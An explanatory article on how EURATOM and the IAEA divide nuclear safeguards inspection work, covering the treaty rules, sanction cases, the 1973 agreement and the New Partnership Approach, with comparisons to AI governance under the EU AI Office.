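# Regional inspection bodies between states and a global inspectorate: EURATOM, ABACC and the EU AI Office

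## Operators, states, regions and the global inspectorate

A group of states sets up a regional inspection body to supervise companies and institutes on their territory. The body also deals with an inspectorate responsible for a worldwide agreement. Two such bodies work in nuclear energy. The European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM), founded in 1957, has inspectors with authority over nuclear companies in the European Union. Brazil and Argentina, former rivals, inspect each other through the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), founded in 1991. Both bodies share their work with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons.

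States sign global agreements, but the things that need checking are often inside a plant run by a company or research institute, known in this field as the "operator". A global inspectorate could reach that plant by dealing with the state alone. Adding a regional body between the state and the global inspectorate might bring better accounts and some independence from the government whose plants are being inspected. It might also send a second team of inspectors to the same plant, or tempt the global inspectorate to rely on what neighbouring states report about each other. These possible benefits and drawbacks also need weighing for artificial intelligence, where the EU already has a regional regulator, the AI Office, but there is no global inspectorate.

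### What the state declares and the IAEA checks

The IAEA secretariat explained in *Modalities of Application of Agency Safeguards in the Middle East* (1989) that joining the agency does not open a country's plants to its inspectors. The state must first consent in a separate safeguards agreement, which it negotiates with the agency. Safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material from its declared or peaceful use.

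Most states must conclude such an agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other parties are non-nuclear-weapon states, which renounce nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities.

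The five nuclear-weapon states have no duty to accept IAEA safeguards, but each has made a "voluntary offer" (IAEA, 2022), under which the state lists some or all of its civilian plants and the agency chooses which to inspect. The states made these offers partly for commercial reasons, because companies in other states feared that only they would bear the burden of inspection.

This difference affects what the IAEA can conclude. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency's finding for the five nuclear-weapon states covered only material "in selected facilities". That material had stayed in peaceful use, or the state had withdrawn it as its agreement allows. For a non-nuclear-weapon state that has granted the fullest access, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful activities.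 The EU has members of both classes, so EURATOM works in some plants that the IAEA must cover and in others, the French ones, that the IAEA may cover but doesn't have to.

Since 1972, negotiators have based IAEA safeguards agreements with non-nuclear-weapon states on one template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153). Under it, the operator measures its nuclear material and keeps records. The state gathers those records in a national accounting system and reports every change in stock to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors then compare the reports with the records and take their own measurements.

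The inspectors' rights are limited. On routine visits they have access only to the accounting records and to "strategic points" agreed in advance. They may not operate anything in the plant. The state can send officials to accompany them, and if it objects to a particular inspector, the agency has to propose someone else.

Why build an international system on national bookkeeping? An article by the IAEA traces the choice to the committee that wrote the template in 1970, whose members wanted a national organization in each state to lay the foundations as far as possible. States also get something for doing this well, namely fewer inspections. The template caps routine inspection in person-days (one inspector at a facility for one day). For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the yearly ceiling is

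30 × √E person-days,

where E is the plant's stock or its annual throughput, whichever is larger, in "effective kilograms", a weight adjusted for enrichment. At E = 500 the ceiling comes to about 671 person-days, roughly three inspectors working there full time. For a reactor it is one sixth of a person-year.

How much of that allowance the IAEA uses depends partly on the quality of the national system. The IAEA is to consider how promptly the state reports, whether the reports agree with the agency's own measurements, and how independent the accounting system is of the operators it covers. A regional body could plausibly do well on all three, and may be more independent than a national ministry that also promotes the country's nuclear industry. The main thing it can offer a global inspectorate is accounts good enough to justify sending fewer inspectors.

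### Counting plutonium

Accounting is the core of the system, and the other techniques support it. Each plant consists, for accounting purposes, of one or more zones whose incoming and outgoing material the operator measures. At the end of a period the operator takes stock and works out the difference between what the books show and what is physically there:

unaccounted-for material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

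(In the IAEA's full version, receipts and shipments stand for all increases and decreases, including material that a plant produces or discards.)

Suppose a fuel plant starts the period with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 190 kg. The books show 510 kg, but the stocktaking finds 507 kg.

500 + 200 − 190 − 507 = 3 kg

Such a number is compared with the "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. For plutonium it is 8 kg, which allows for losses during manufacture. The missing 3 kg is well under that, but this alone does not clear the plant of suspicion.

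Whether a gap is suspicious depends on how accurately the plant can measure its material. Where operators handle sealed, countable items such as fuel assemblies, the difference should be zero, and any other result needs investigating. Where they handle powders and liquids, the IAEA expects some difference, because every measurement has an error and processing makes the count less exact. Inspectors therefore combine the errors in all four terms into one uncertainty for the whole balance. A gap of 3 kg would be unremarkable if the standard deviation were 2 kg, but if it were 0.5 kg, the gap would be six standard deviations from zero and would need explaining. The IAEA also adds up the differences over several periods, because a thief could take material in small amounts over time. Three consecutive periods with 3 kg missing make 9 kg, which is more than a significant quantity.

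The weakness of this method is that all four numbers come from the operator. An operator who has removed 3 kg can record a shipment of 193 kg when only 190 kg left the plant, and the balance comes out at exactly zero. One way to catch this is to compare that record with the receiving plant's, which shows 190 kg because the plant weighs the delivery. If the receiving plant is in another country, someone needs access to both plants' records. A regional body has this access for shipments among its members, while a national authority normally does not. This advantage is limited, though, because the IAEA also matches shipments with receipts, both within countries and across borders.

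Seals show whether anyone has opened a container since an inspector closed it. Cameras monitor the store when no inspector is there, so the agency does not have to measure everything again on every visit. Laboratories analyse samples to measure how much plutonium or uranium an item contains, and cloth wiped over surfaces can pick up traces of undeclared work. "Timely detection" means inspecting often enough to notice a diversion before anyone could make weapon components from the material. The IAEA estimates that making them takes 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal, 1 to 3 weeks from pure plutonium compounds and 1 to 3 months from plutonium still in spent fuel.

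However good a regional body's accounts are, they don't help detect material that was never entered in them. Baker (2023) finds in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the original system, designed around declared plants, repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to a weapon while under inspection. In response, the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997, under which a state gives the agency more information and wider access so that it can look for undeclared activity. Baker finds no known major failures where that protocol applies. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because he also finds only a few known attempts at serious violations across the strongest nuclear verification systems, and undetected violations would not appear in the record.

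### Substitution, parallel inspection and shared work

A regional body could relate to a global inspectorate in three ways, and the imaginary plant with its 507 kg shows how they differ.

Under substitution, the regional body inspects and the global inspectorate accepts the result. (The IAEA also uses "substitution" in an unrelated sense, for swapping one batch of material for another.) Regional inspectors count the 507 kg and report the figure to the IAEA. This is by far the cheapest arrangement, but if the regional inspectors overlooked the false shipping record, or noticed it and kept quiet, probably nobody outside the region would find out. In 1989 the IAEA's secretariat described the agency's aim as providing evidence from which all member states can draw their own conclusions. A state on another continent has little reason to accept a group of allies' assurance about one of their own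 members.

In parallel inspection, the other extreme, each body does the whole job separately. Two teams count the same 507 kg and put separate seals on the same door, and the operator has to either interrupt work twice or accommodate a larger group of inspectors. This leaves no doubt about the global inspectorate's independence, but it saves it no work, and the regional body provides little more than a second opinion.

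As a compromise, the two bodies plan inspections together and use common equipment, but each evaluates the evidence for itself. One camera films the store, and both receive the pictures. A regional inspector might draw the plutonium sample while an IAEA inspector watches and takes a duplicate for the agency's laboratory. Each body then calculates the 3 kg and decides what it means. The IAEA's conclusion must be independent, meaning that it rests on evidence the agency can vouch for itself and not on its partner's word.

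The IAEA accepts this last arrangement, and its 1972 template leaves little room for the others. Paragraph 7 requires the agency to make "independent measurements and observations", which rules out substituting another body's work for its own. Paragraph 31 requires it to make "full use" of the state's accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication, which is hard to reconcile with doing everything twice. Both paragraphs refer to a state's system, but the IAEA applies the same reasoning to regional systems. It describes its 1992 arrangement with EURATOM, the New Partnership Approach, as a way to economize on equipment and inspection effort while keeping its ability to verify independently.

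Before the IAEA uses a device jointly with a regional body, it has to authorize that particular joint use and set procedures that protect the independence of its conclusions. It also needs assurance that the data come from that device and that nobody has altered them. If someone compromises a component on which the device's security depends, the IAEA can no longer rely on the data for its conclusions, even if the partner is honest.

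The template does not specify when duplication becomes "unnecessary". Most of the savings disappear if an IAEA inspector has to accompany every regional inspector for every measurement. But if the IAEA inspector stays in Vienna and only reads the partner's files, regional inspection has replaced the IAEA's own. Practical arrangements fall between these extremes, and two reasonable inspectorates could disagree about how much duplication is necessary.

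A regional safeguards system can replace a national one. Södersten (2019), in *The Changing Landscape of Non-proliferation and the EU*, compared four countries for the Swedish nuclear regulator. Germany and Spain have no separate national safeguards authority and leave the work to the European and international levels. Sweden and Finland kept theirs when they joined the EU, which EU law permits but does not require. A Swedish operator must therefore follow three layers of rules, and a German operator two. A regional body thus adds a layer only when states keep their own authorities. Södersten suspects that this difference puts operators on an unequal footing, though she calls her findings descriptive because she studied so few countries.

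### A regional AI regulator with nothing above it

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act. These models can do a wide range of tasks, and the Act empowers the Office to make demands of the companies that develop them. Because no global AI inspectorate exists, the only way to judge how the AI Office would share work with one is to compare it with bodies that have done something similar.

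The nuclear comparison has some support. Baker considers what verifying a hypothetical AI treaty would involve, concentrating on the training of models with very large numbers of specialized chips. He finds several difficulties that nuclear verification also faces: the rules would bind companies as well as governments, the inspected parties would have secrets to protect, and inspectors would have to track a whole country's stock of goods with both harmless and dangerous uses. He expects these to be manageable, but only if somebody first develops ways to inspect chips without exposing what runs on them and sets up an initial, incomplete verification system that states can later extend. Writing in 2023, he also thought states would accept less expense and intrusion for AI than they had for nuclear weapons, because they took the danger less seriously.

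Baker's advice to begin with an incomplete system fits the nuclear history, in which each of the strongest verification systems grew out of a weaker one. That history also makes it look less odd that AI has a regional body before a global agreement. EURATOM, Europe's regional nuclear inspectorate, was created thirteen years before the NPT entered into force and later helped to verify that treaty.

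## EURATOM: inspectors with authority over nuclear companies

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the treaty creating EURATOM in March 1957, and it took effect on 1 January 1958. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *EURATOM* lists a common market in nuclear materials and a guaranteed supply of fuel among the organization's purposes, alongside making sure nobody diverts the material.

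EURATOM's safeguards were partly a way to get nuclear fuel. In the 1950s the United States was the world's leading supplier of fissile material, and as Södersten explains, it wanted to track its exports and be certain that buyers used them only for civilian purposes. Its agreements with most individual countries therefore gave American inspectors the right to visit. Granting that right would have infringed the new community's sovereignty. Because EURATOM had its own inspectors, it could take direct responsibility for the fuel, and the United States could leave American inspections out of their agreement.

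The other motive was to keep West Germany from building a bomb in secret. Common inspection would prevent any of the six members from doing so, but Germany was the one the others most wanted to restrain. The treaty doesn't prohibit nuclear weapons, so it didn't stop a member from building them openly. The negotiators discussed a ban but left it out, and they exempted material meant for defence from inspection.

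Critics objected that the six were inspecting themselves. The historian John Krige used the phrase "the problem of self-inspection" in the title of a 2015 article on EURATOM and the IAEA, which Södersten cites as a critique of the arrangement. Unlike the IAEA, the European Commission, which runs EURATOM's safeguards, can assign inspectors to their home countries. A German inspector could therefore check a German plant for an institution in which Germany has a say.

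EURATOM's answer was that it had to satisfy its suppliers. The treaty obliges the Commission to keep the safeguards promises that EURATOM makes to other countries, and those countries would stop believing the promises if inspectors protected national or industrial interests. Södersten notes that this credibility still mattered when the United States and EURATOM renewed their agreement in 1996. The answer is fairly convincing for the United States, which could stop selling fuel, but much less so for countries that sold the six member states nothing and had no such leverage. Those countries got inspectors from outside the region only through a 1973 agreement that brought in the IAEA.

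### What the treaty demands of a plant

Articles 77 to 85 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) contain the safeguards rules. Article 77 requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from the use its owner has declared, and that companies comply with the supply rules and with EURATOM's promises to other countries and organizations. Most of the duties in the articles that follow fall on operators, including state-owned ones.

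Oversight begins with the plant's design. Under Article 78 of the EURATOM Treaty, anyone who sets up or runs an installation for producing, separating or using nuclear material must declare its "basic technical characteristics" to the Commission. If the plant will chemically process spent fuel, which separates out the plutonium, the Commission must also approve the technique.

The Commission then uses the declaration to write rules for that plant. After consulting the operator and the government, it issues a decision that sets the accounting zones, the points where the operator measures material, how often the operator takes inventory, and the arrangements for seals and cameras.

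Article 79 requires operating records for material in the plant and in transit. It leaves the details to a regulation, which the Commission writes and the member governments approve in the Council. Under the current regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), most operators report changes in stock every month, within 15 days of the month's end. They also take stock every calendar year, with at most 14 months between counts, and send in the balance within 30 days. The imaginary plant with 3 kg of plutonium missing would have to report the gap by that deadline. If an operator thinks that an unusual incident may have caused a loss, it must send a special report without waiting for the next balance.

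Article 80 lets the Commission require companies to deposit surplus fissile material in a store that it supervises. According to Södersten, the Commission doesn't use this power.

Article 81 gives inspectors access "at all times" to "all places and data" and to everyone whose job involves the material or equipment under safeguards, as far as the safeguards require. This is much broader than the IAEA's routine access to records and strategic points. The Commission consults a government before an inspector's first assignment in its country, and that consultation covers all later visits. The government may send officials along, but they may not delay the inspector.

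The Commission can also inspect a company without any reason to suspect it of an infringement. Södersten contrasts this with EU competition law, under which the Commission investigates suspected infringements.

If someone opposes an inspection, the Commission applies to the President of the European Court of Justice for an order, and the President has three days to decide. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the President's approval afterwards. In both cases, the national authorities must ensure that the inspectors get access.

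Under Article 82, inspectors report any infringement to the Commission, which can set the government a deadline for ending it. If the government misses the deadline, the Commission or another member state can go directly to the Court. Unlike in ordinary EU cases, the government doesn't first get a chance to submit its observations. Södersten takes this as a sign of how urgent the founders considered such breaches.

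Article 83 allows the Commission to punish the company itself. The sanctions, in order of severity, are:

- a warning;
- withdrawal of special benefits, such as financial or technical assistance;
- up to four months under an administrator or board, which the Commission and the government choose together;
- withdrawal of some or all of the company's nuclear material.

The available sanctions do not include fines. Withdrawing benefits only hurts a company that receives them, so many companies face no sanction between a warning and losing control of the plant. An appeal suspends a sanction unless the Court orders otherwise.

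These sanctions are the clearest example of what EURATOM can do that the IAEA cannot. The IAEA deals with states and cannot punish a company. If it finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, the remedy is diplomatic pressure or, at the extreme, sanctions by the UN Security Council. Those remedies would be far out of proportion to a fuel manufacturer's faulty shipping record.

Article 84 forbids discrimination based on the intended use of the material and contains the exemption for defence. Article 85 lets the Council adapt the procedures without national ratification, by unanimous vote on a proposal from the Commission and after consulting the European Parliament. Södersten wrote in 2018 that the Council had never used Article 85.

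### Four months for a mistake

A case involving Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF), a company in Lingen, Germany, with an American parent, tested how strictly the Commission could apply these rules. ANF mistakenly shipped nuclear material to its parent in the United States without telling the Commission beforehand. It also didn't enter the export in its accounting and operating records, which therefore still showed the material in Lingen. When the mistake was discovered, ANF told the Commission and EURATOM's Supply Agency, which handles contracts for nuclear fuel.

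In decision *90/413/Euratom* of 1 August 1990, the European Commission found that ANF had breached Article 79 by failing to announce the export and by breaking the rules on records. It placed part of the company's operations under a board of administrators for four months, the second most severe sanction available. It appointed the board in a further decision later that month.

ANF asked the European Court of Justice to annul the sanction. An appeal normally suspends a sanction, so the Commission applied for immediate enforcement. *Order of the Court* (1990), issued on 7 December, deals with that application. More than two years later, the Court upheld the sanction in *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) 21 January 1993* (1993), Case C-308/90. Södersten sets out the Court's reasons.

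ANF argued that an accident couldn't be a serious breach, especially as the material had always stayed with the company and its parent. The Court held that it didn't matter that this was an accident, because the Commission still hadn't been informed in advance.

The company also argued that the breach was already over. It drew on competition law, where some payments punish past conduct and others press a company to stop what it's doing. It claimed that administration served the second purpose and made no sense once the breach had ended. The Court replied that the EURATOM treaty does not distinguish between continuing and past infringements, and that Article 83 is meant to make safeguards effective.

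Finally, ANF argued that the sanction was disproportionate, since the company had acted as soon as the incident came to light and hadn't prevented the Commission from doing its job. The Court answered that any infringement of these rules by a company is serious. Where several infringements overlap, it considered the most severe available sanction appropriate, as in certain national legal systems. Administrators could also introduce measures to prevent another mistake, and ANF's cooperation didn't remove the need for them.

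This is harsh, but it suits a system that relies on accounting records. Before an export, an inspector can open the container and measure what is in it. Afterwards, the inspector depends on the records of the sender and the receiver, which in this case belonged to the same corporate group. But a company gains little by admitting a violation if doing so doesn't reduce the sanction.

The Commission was far more lenient in 1997 with Enusa, a Spanish nuclear company that had also sent undeclared material to the United States through human error. It issued a warning and required a report on how Enusa would prevent a repetition, whereas the other company got a board of administrators for much the same mistake. The Commission gave weight to Enusa's good record and attentive attitude, which may explain the difference.

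Another Spanish case, more worrying for the inspectors, involved an engineering school in Madrid that had a nuclear installation it should have declared when Spain joined EURATOM in 1986. The Commission learned of it only in 1994, from the Spanish authorities, when the school wanted to export it. The installation hadn't operated after 1986 and no longer held nuclear material, so no harm followed, and the school received only a warning. But for eight years EURATOM's inspectors couldn't use their right of access to "all places" to check the installation, because they didn't know it existed.

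### Civilian plants in France and the exemption for defence

EURATOM checks whether nuclear material goes to the use its owner has declared, not whether that use is peaceful. In Germany the difference hardly matters, because the NPT rules out declaring a use in weapons. France is allowed to have nuclear weapons, and it was able to develop them as a founding member of EURATOM without breaking the EURATOM treaty.

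EURATOM safeguards all civilian nuclear material in France. According to Södersten, the plants that reprocess spent fuel at La Hague in France and, before Britain left EURATOM, at Sellafield in England accounted for a substantial part of the safeguards budget.

EURATOM spends heavily on checking states that can lawfully build bombs, again because foreign suppliers want assurance that their material stays in civilian use wherever in the Community it ends up.

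These inspections could be demanding. A 1992 case in the legal database Lexaris concerned a dispute over unaccounted-for material at the UK Atomic Energy Authority. The problems included unrecorded transfers and tanks with unmeasured contents. An internal inquiry and a new stocktaking both considerably reduced the amount unaccounted for, but the EURATOM inspectors confirmed their earlier findings.

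The defence exemption in Article 84 is quite narrow as written. It covers material "in the course of being specially processed" for defence needs, and material that the military stores or deploys under an operational plan after such processing. In a 2005 case about Jason, a British military reactor, the Court went further and held that the whole treaty does not apply to military uses of nuclear energy. The Advocate General, who advises the Court's judges, had argued that Article 84 exempted only some defence material. Södersten concludes that the Article 84 exemption has lost its significance since that ruling.

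The 2025 regulation turns this into rules for France. The rules don't apply to plants and material that France has assigned to defence. If France might assign them to defence later, it agrees with the Commission how far the rules apply. In plants that handle civilian and military material at the same time, inspectors keep their rights over the civilian part, but the operator may withhold details of the plant for national security reasons.

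France therefore decides which nuclear material it assigns to defence. EURATOM can send administrators into a company that mislabels a civilian shipment, but it has no comparable power over material that a government has lawfully assigned to defence.

### With or without a national authority

The safeguards regulation addresses companies directly and gives national authorities a minor role. The Commission consults governments, and they receive copies of what operators send to it. Södersten interviewed officials in four countries to find out why Germany and Spain have no separate national authority, while Sweden and Finland kept theirs when they joined the EU in 1995.

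Timing is much of the reason Germany and Spain did not build their own national safeguards systems. Germany was a founding member of EURATOM, and in the early years no international rule required it to set up a national system. EURATOM later asked whether it wanted one, and Germany declined. Spain joined EURATOM before ratifying the NPT, so it had no obligations under that treaty that might have led it to build its own system first. It ratified the NPT in 1987 after considerable pressure, some of it from the EURATOM Supply Agency, which had refused to conclude contracts for Spanish firms.

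Sweden and Finland had been parties to the NPT for decades and already had working authorities. Swedish officials worried about what would happen if EURATOM didn't do its job and who would be to blame if material went missing. A bribery scandal involving the German company Transnuklear had strengthened the case for national control. Sweden also wanted to keep its expertise, and Södersten suspects that the authority's staff may have resisted giving up their work. For Finland, she points to its border with Russia and its wish for an independent energy supply.

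EURATOM, the IAEA and the national authority, STUK, all inspect Finnish nuclear operators. STUK examines accounts, plants and transport arrangements itself, and the law also requires it to attend every EURATOM and IAEA inspection. The Swedish authority is less intrusive. It accompanies the international inspectors and uses what it learns in its own checks, which are less frequent and focus on auditing the operator's accounting system. Swedish law generally requires it to attend IAEA inspections, but it decides case by case whether to join EURATOM's.

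German and Spanish operators get fewer visits and have to manage more for themselves. The Additional Protocol, for example, requires a description of each nuclear site. In Sweden and Finland the national authority submits it, while German operators have to name their own representative to do so. A section of the German economics ministry helps companies interpret the rules but doesn't supervise them. Spanish operators send their monthly accounts to EURATOM with a copy to the ministry.

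Södersten asks whether a national authority would have prevented the ANF and Enusa exports, since both companies were in countries without one, but she thinks the evidence is too thin for a conclusion. Answering the question would require counting similar mistakes in Sweden and Finland, which have national authorities.

A government remains responsible for safeguards even if it leaves the inspections to EURATOM. Germany has no safeguards inspectors, but it still answers to the IAEA for its obligations under the NPT. German law therefore requires EURATOM officials to be present at every IAEA inspection. Spain has a similar agreement with the Commission.

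### A smaller inspectorate with newer rules

EURATOM had 161 inspectors in 2014, and they carried out 1,234 inspections. Södersten compares this with a 2003 estimate of roughly 200 inspectors and 2,000 inspections a year. That is about a fifth fewer inspectors and almost two fifths fewer inspections, over a period in which the EU took in 13 new members. In 2018 she described the Commission's report on 2014 as the latest it had made public, so these figures don't show how large the inspectorate is now. The number of inspections also doesn't measure effort well, because an inspection can be short or long.

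A new safeguards regulation came into force on 6 July 2025, replacing one from 2005 (European Commission, 2025). The Commission had evaluated the old rules in 2022 and found that they worked but were becoming less effective as technology and the nuclear industry changed. The new regulation mainly changes what operators have to report and when. The inspectors' access and the four sanctions stay the same because they are set out in the treaty.

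The most important change concerns new plants. The operator of a reactor or other major installation must now send a preliminary declaration as soon as it has settled the main design options. By the time it first applies for a construction licence, it must also provide the available information on the plant's purpose, type and capacity. The aim is to plan for safeguards during design, because it's much easier to make room for a camera then than in a finished, radioactive building. Abravito's *Newcleo submits its SMR design to Euratom for safeguards assessment* reports an early example, in which the French-based company Newcleo submitted the design of a small lead-cooled reactor.

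Holders of small amounts get lighter treatment. A government can ask to group them into a single reporting unit, which a national authority supervises, as long as the group holds no more than one effective kilogram in total. For plutonium this is simply 1 kg. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula is

effective kilograms = weight in kilograms × enrichment².

One effective kilogram is therefore 25 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, or 625 kg at 4% (625 × 0.04² = 1). The limit allows far more uranium at lower enrichment, which is harder to turn into a weapon.

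The regulation also covers facilities that barely existed in 2005, such as underground repositories for spent fuel, and it requires electronic reporting. The questionnaires for describing plants have applied since December 2025, but most of the new accounting forms don't apply until October 2028.

ANF's mistake would still be a breach. An operator must announce an export of more than one effective kilogram at least eight working days before packing it. The same applies to smaller shipments to one country if they total more than that within 12 months. If the country that supplied the material has a right to approve the transfer, the operator must wait for the Commission to confirm that the country has agreed. Operators also label material with codes showing which foreign agreements apply to it. The EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)793* (2023), which reproduces the Commission's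 case for the reform, describes the consent requirement in those agreements as longstanding. EURATOM's inspectors still spend part of their time checking compliance with commitments to foreign suppliers.

The Commission's 2023 proposal would also have made companies report transfers of equipment, technology and other non-nuclear items when a foreign agreement covered them. The regulation adopted in 2025 applies only to nuclear material.

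## EURATOM and the IAEA: from double inspection to divided work

Five of EURATOM's six founders, all but France, would have to accept IAEA inspection if they joined the NPT. EURATOM already inspected their plants, and these countries didn't want a new inspectorate to weaken that system or repeat its work.

EURATOM's members began protecting its inspection system while the NPT was still a draft, by suggesting the wording that lets a group of states arrange safeguards together, as Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, explains in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). When the five members without nuclear weapons signed the treaty, they declared that inspection would have to rest on an agreement between the IAEA, EURATOM and its members, and that this agreement must not affect their existing rights and obligations. They didn't ratify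 the NPT until they had that agreement. This probably gave them considerable leverage, because the treaty would have been worth much less without West Germany.

### The agreement of 1973

The parties signed the agreement in Brussels on 5 April 1973. Denmark and Ireland had joined the Community by then, so seven states took part. The IAEA published the text as *The Text of the Agreement between Belgium, Denmark* (1973), better known by its document number, INFCIRC/193.

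Articles 2 to 4 contain the core of the bargain. Article 2 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to ensure that safeguards are applied to all nuclear material in peaceful use in these states, so EURATOM's presence exempts no civilian plant from IAEA safeguards.

Under Article 3, EURATOM undertakes to cooperate in establishing that nobody diverts the material to nuclear weapons. This widened its job, since its own treaty requires it only to check that users put the material to the purpose they declared. The IAEA must verify EURATOM's findings and make "independent measurements and observations", but it must also take "due account" of how effective EURATOM's system is. Article 4 commits all the parties to avoiding unnecessary duplication.

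Much of this wording comes from the IAEA's 1972 template, with EURATOM in place of the state. These articles alone would have given EURATOM roughly the standing of a good national accounting system. The Protocol, a set of additional articles in the agreement that divides up the inspection work, gave it considerably higher standing.

Under the Protocol, EURATOM collects the operators' reports, checks them and keeps central accounts. It sends the IAEA inventory changes every month, and material balances whenever operators take inventory. The two bodies jointly examine the design of each plant. EURATOM proposes how to inspect the plant and how much effort this will take, and the two then agree on the maximum effort for routine inspection under normal conditions. This maximum applies only while EURATOM keeps up its own inspections and reports, which protects the IAEA if EURATOM cuts back.

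Under Article 14 of the Protocol, the IAEA inspects plants at the same time as EURATOM, but attends only some of EURATOM's inspections. It is supposed to watch EURATOM's inspectors whenever that is enough to achieve its purpose. IAEA inspectors can do other work themselves if the two bodies agreed on it beforehand, or if it proves essential and urgent and nobody could have foreseen the need.

Several other articles help the IAEA make use of EURATOM's inspections. EURATOM tells the IAEA in advance the number, type and contents of the items inspectors will check, so that the IAEA can decide on statistical grounds which inspections to attend. Afterwards EURATOM gives the IAEA its working papers from those inspections and inspection reports for all the others. The IAEA's samples normally come from the same randomly selected batches as EURATOM's.

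Mildenstein concludes that the Protocol gives the IAEA a right to be present and observe, while EURATOM keeps general control of the schedule. That arrangement is hard to reconcile with the independent measurements provided for in Article 3. An IAEA inspector who watches a EURATOM inspector weigh a can of plutonium is observing EURATOM's measurement rather than making an independent one. The agreement leaves the two bodies to work out, plant by plant, how much the IAEA must measure for itself.

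They do this mainly through a Liaison Committee, which meets every year at a senior level and more often at a working level. If talks fail, any party can take a dispute to a tribunal of five arbitrators. No party has ever done so under this or any other IAEA safeguards agreement.

### Observation and joint teams

At first, EURATOM and the IAEA inspected in two ways. In plants that handled only natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium, they used "observation", in which EURATOM's inspectors did the work while IAEA inspectors watched. To follow everything, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as EURATOM did. In enrichment plants and in plants with plutonium or highly enriched uranium that hadn't yet been in a reactor, inspectors from both bodies worked together in "joint teams".

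Observation tied the IAEA's effort to EURATOM's, even though only one team did the measuring. If EURATOM sent four inspectors to a plant where the IAEA needed only one, the IAEA had to send four as well. EURATOM had its own reasons to inspect intensively, including its promises to foreign suppliers. Joint teams were meant to avoid repeated work and make inspections less intrusive, but Mildenstein finds that they systematically duplicated routine inspections.

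*Safeguards in the European Union*, a 1995 article by Thorstensen and Chitumbo, two officials in the IAEA's safeguards department, gives figures for the worst cases. With joint teams, the IAEA spent 650 person-days a year at one plant making mixed-oxide fuel, which contains plutonium as well as uranium, and about 400 at another. It spent 450 at a plant making ordinary uranium fuel under the observation arrangement. The IAEA's template agreement would allow at most 671 person-days a year at a plant with 500 effective kilograms of material.

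The officials call these plants extreme cases and the effort much higher than necessary, but fuel fabrication plants accounted for 60% of the inspection effort under the agreement, even though there were very few of them. The arrangements that replaced observation and joint teams covered seven of about 130 facilities.

The laboratories duplicated work too. In 1990 the IAEA took more than 300 samples for analysis within EURATOM's territory. Thorstensen and Chitumbo assume that EURATOM took at least as many, which would make more than 600, and estimate that about half would have been enough. Their assumption is plausible because under the Protocol both bodies sample the same batches. The two inspectorates were also developing separate video surveillance systems for the same job.

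### One job, one person

In September 1991 the Liaison Committee set up a working group to find a better method. In April 1992 the group recommended abandoning both observation and joint teams. On 28 April, Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, and António Cardoso e Cunha, the European commissioner for energy, signed the New Partnership Approach in Brussels.

The approach's best-known principle is "one job, one person". If a container needs weighing, one inspector weighs it and both bodies use the result. The IAEA no longer has to send a second inspector just to watch the first. But the IAEA can rely on someone else's measurement only if it can check it, so the approach adds quality controls.

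One possible control is to repeat a random selection of the measurements. Suppose that the 507 kg of plutonium in the imaginary fuel plant is in 100 containers of about 5 kg each. A EURATOM inspector weighs all of them, and an IAEA inspector then reweighs *k*. If *m* of the recorded weights are false, the probability that the IAEA picks at least one of them is

1 − C(100 − m, k) / C(100, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* containers out of *n*.

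Someone who wants a significant quantity, 8 kg, could take 0.8 kg from each of ten containers. If the IAEA reweighs ten containers at random, it has a 67% chance of picking at least one of those. If it reweighs twenty, the chance is 90%. But the thief could instead empty two containers and falsify only two weights, which lowers the chance to 19% with ten reweighed and 36% with twenty.

Repeating a sample of the work is therefore quite good at exposing widespread falsification but poor at exposing a few large falsifications. Seals and cameras are better suited to catching the large ones, because these require someone to open or move whole containers. A quick check that no container is empty would also help, and takes much less time than precise weighing.

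The New Partnership Approach made more use of such equipment, partly so that inspectors could visit less often. Inspectors had been continuously present at one mixed-oxide plant, and Thorstensen and Chitumbo expected instruments to reduce their presence to four or five days a month. At plants making low-enriched uranium fuel, the two bodies agreed on one check of the annual stocktaking and at most five visits between stocktakings. They were also discussing instruments that would measure every finished fuel assembly without an inspector present.

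For ordinary power reactors (those without mixed-oxide fuel), the agreed scheme consisted of:

- one check of the physical stock each year;
- three quarterly visits in between, which a single inspector from either body could make;
- further inspections when spent fuel left the reactor site.

EURATOM inspectors could install and remove the sealed cameras during the visits in between. The cameras carried devices that recorded where they had been, so the IAEA could confirm that the pictures came from the right place. Inspectors from both bodies then reviewed the recordings together in Luxembourg, where EURATOM's safeguards department is based.

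The two bodies also agreed to share laboratory capacity, which reduces the number of samples they have to take and transport. They planned to train inspectors and develop equipment together, and to buy some of it jointly.

### Partnership or delegation

This raised the question of whether the IAEA was still inspecting these plants or had handed the job to EURATOM. In June 1992, Blix told the IAEA's board that he assumed member states would accept a genuine partnership but reject arrangements "tantamount to a delegation of our safeguards tasks". The IAEA had to have access to all the information it needed and be able to draw its own conclusions.

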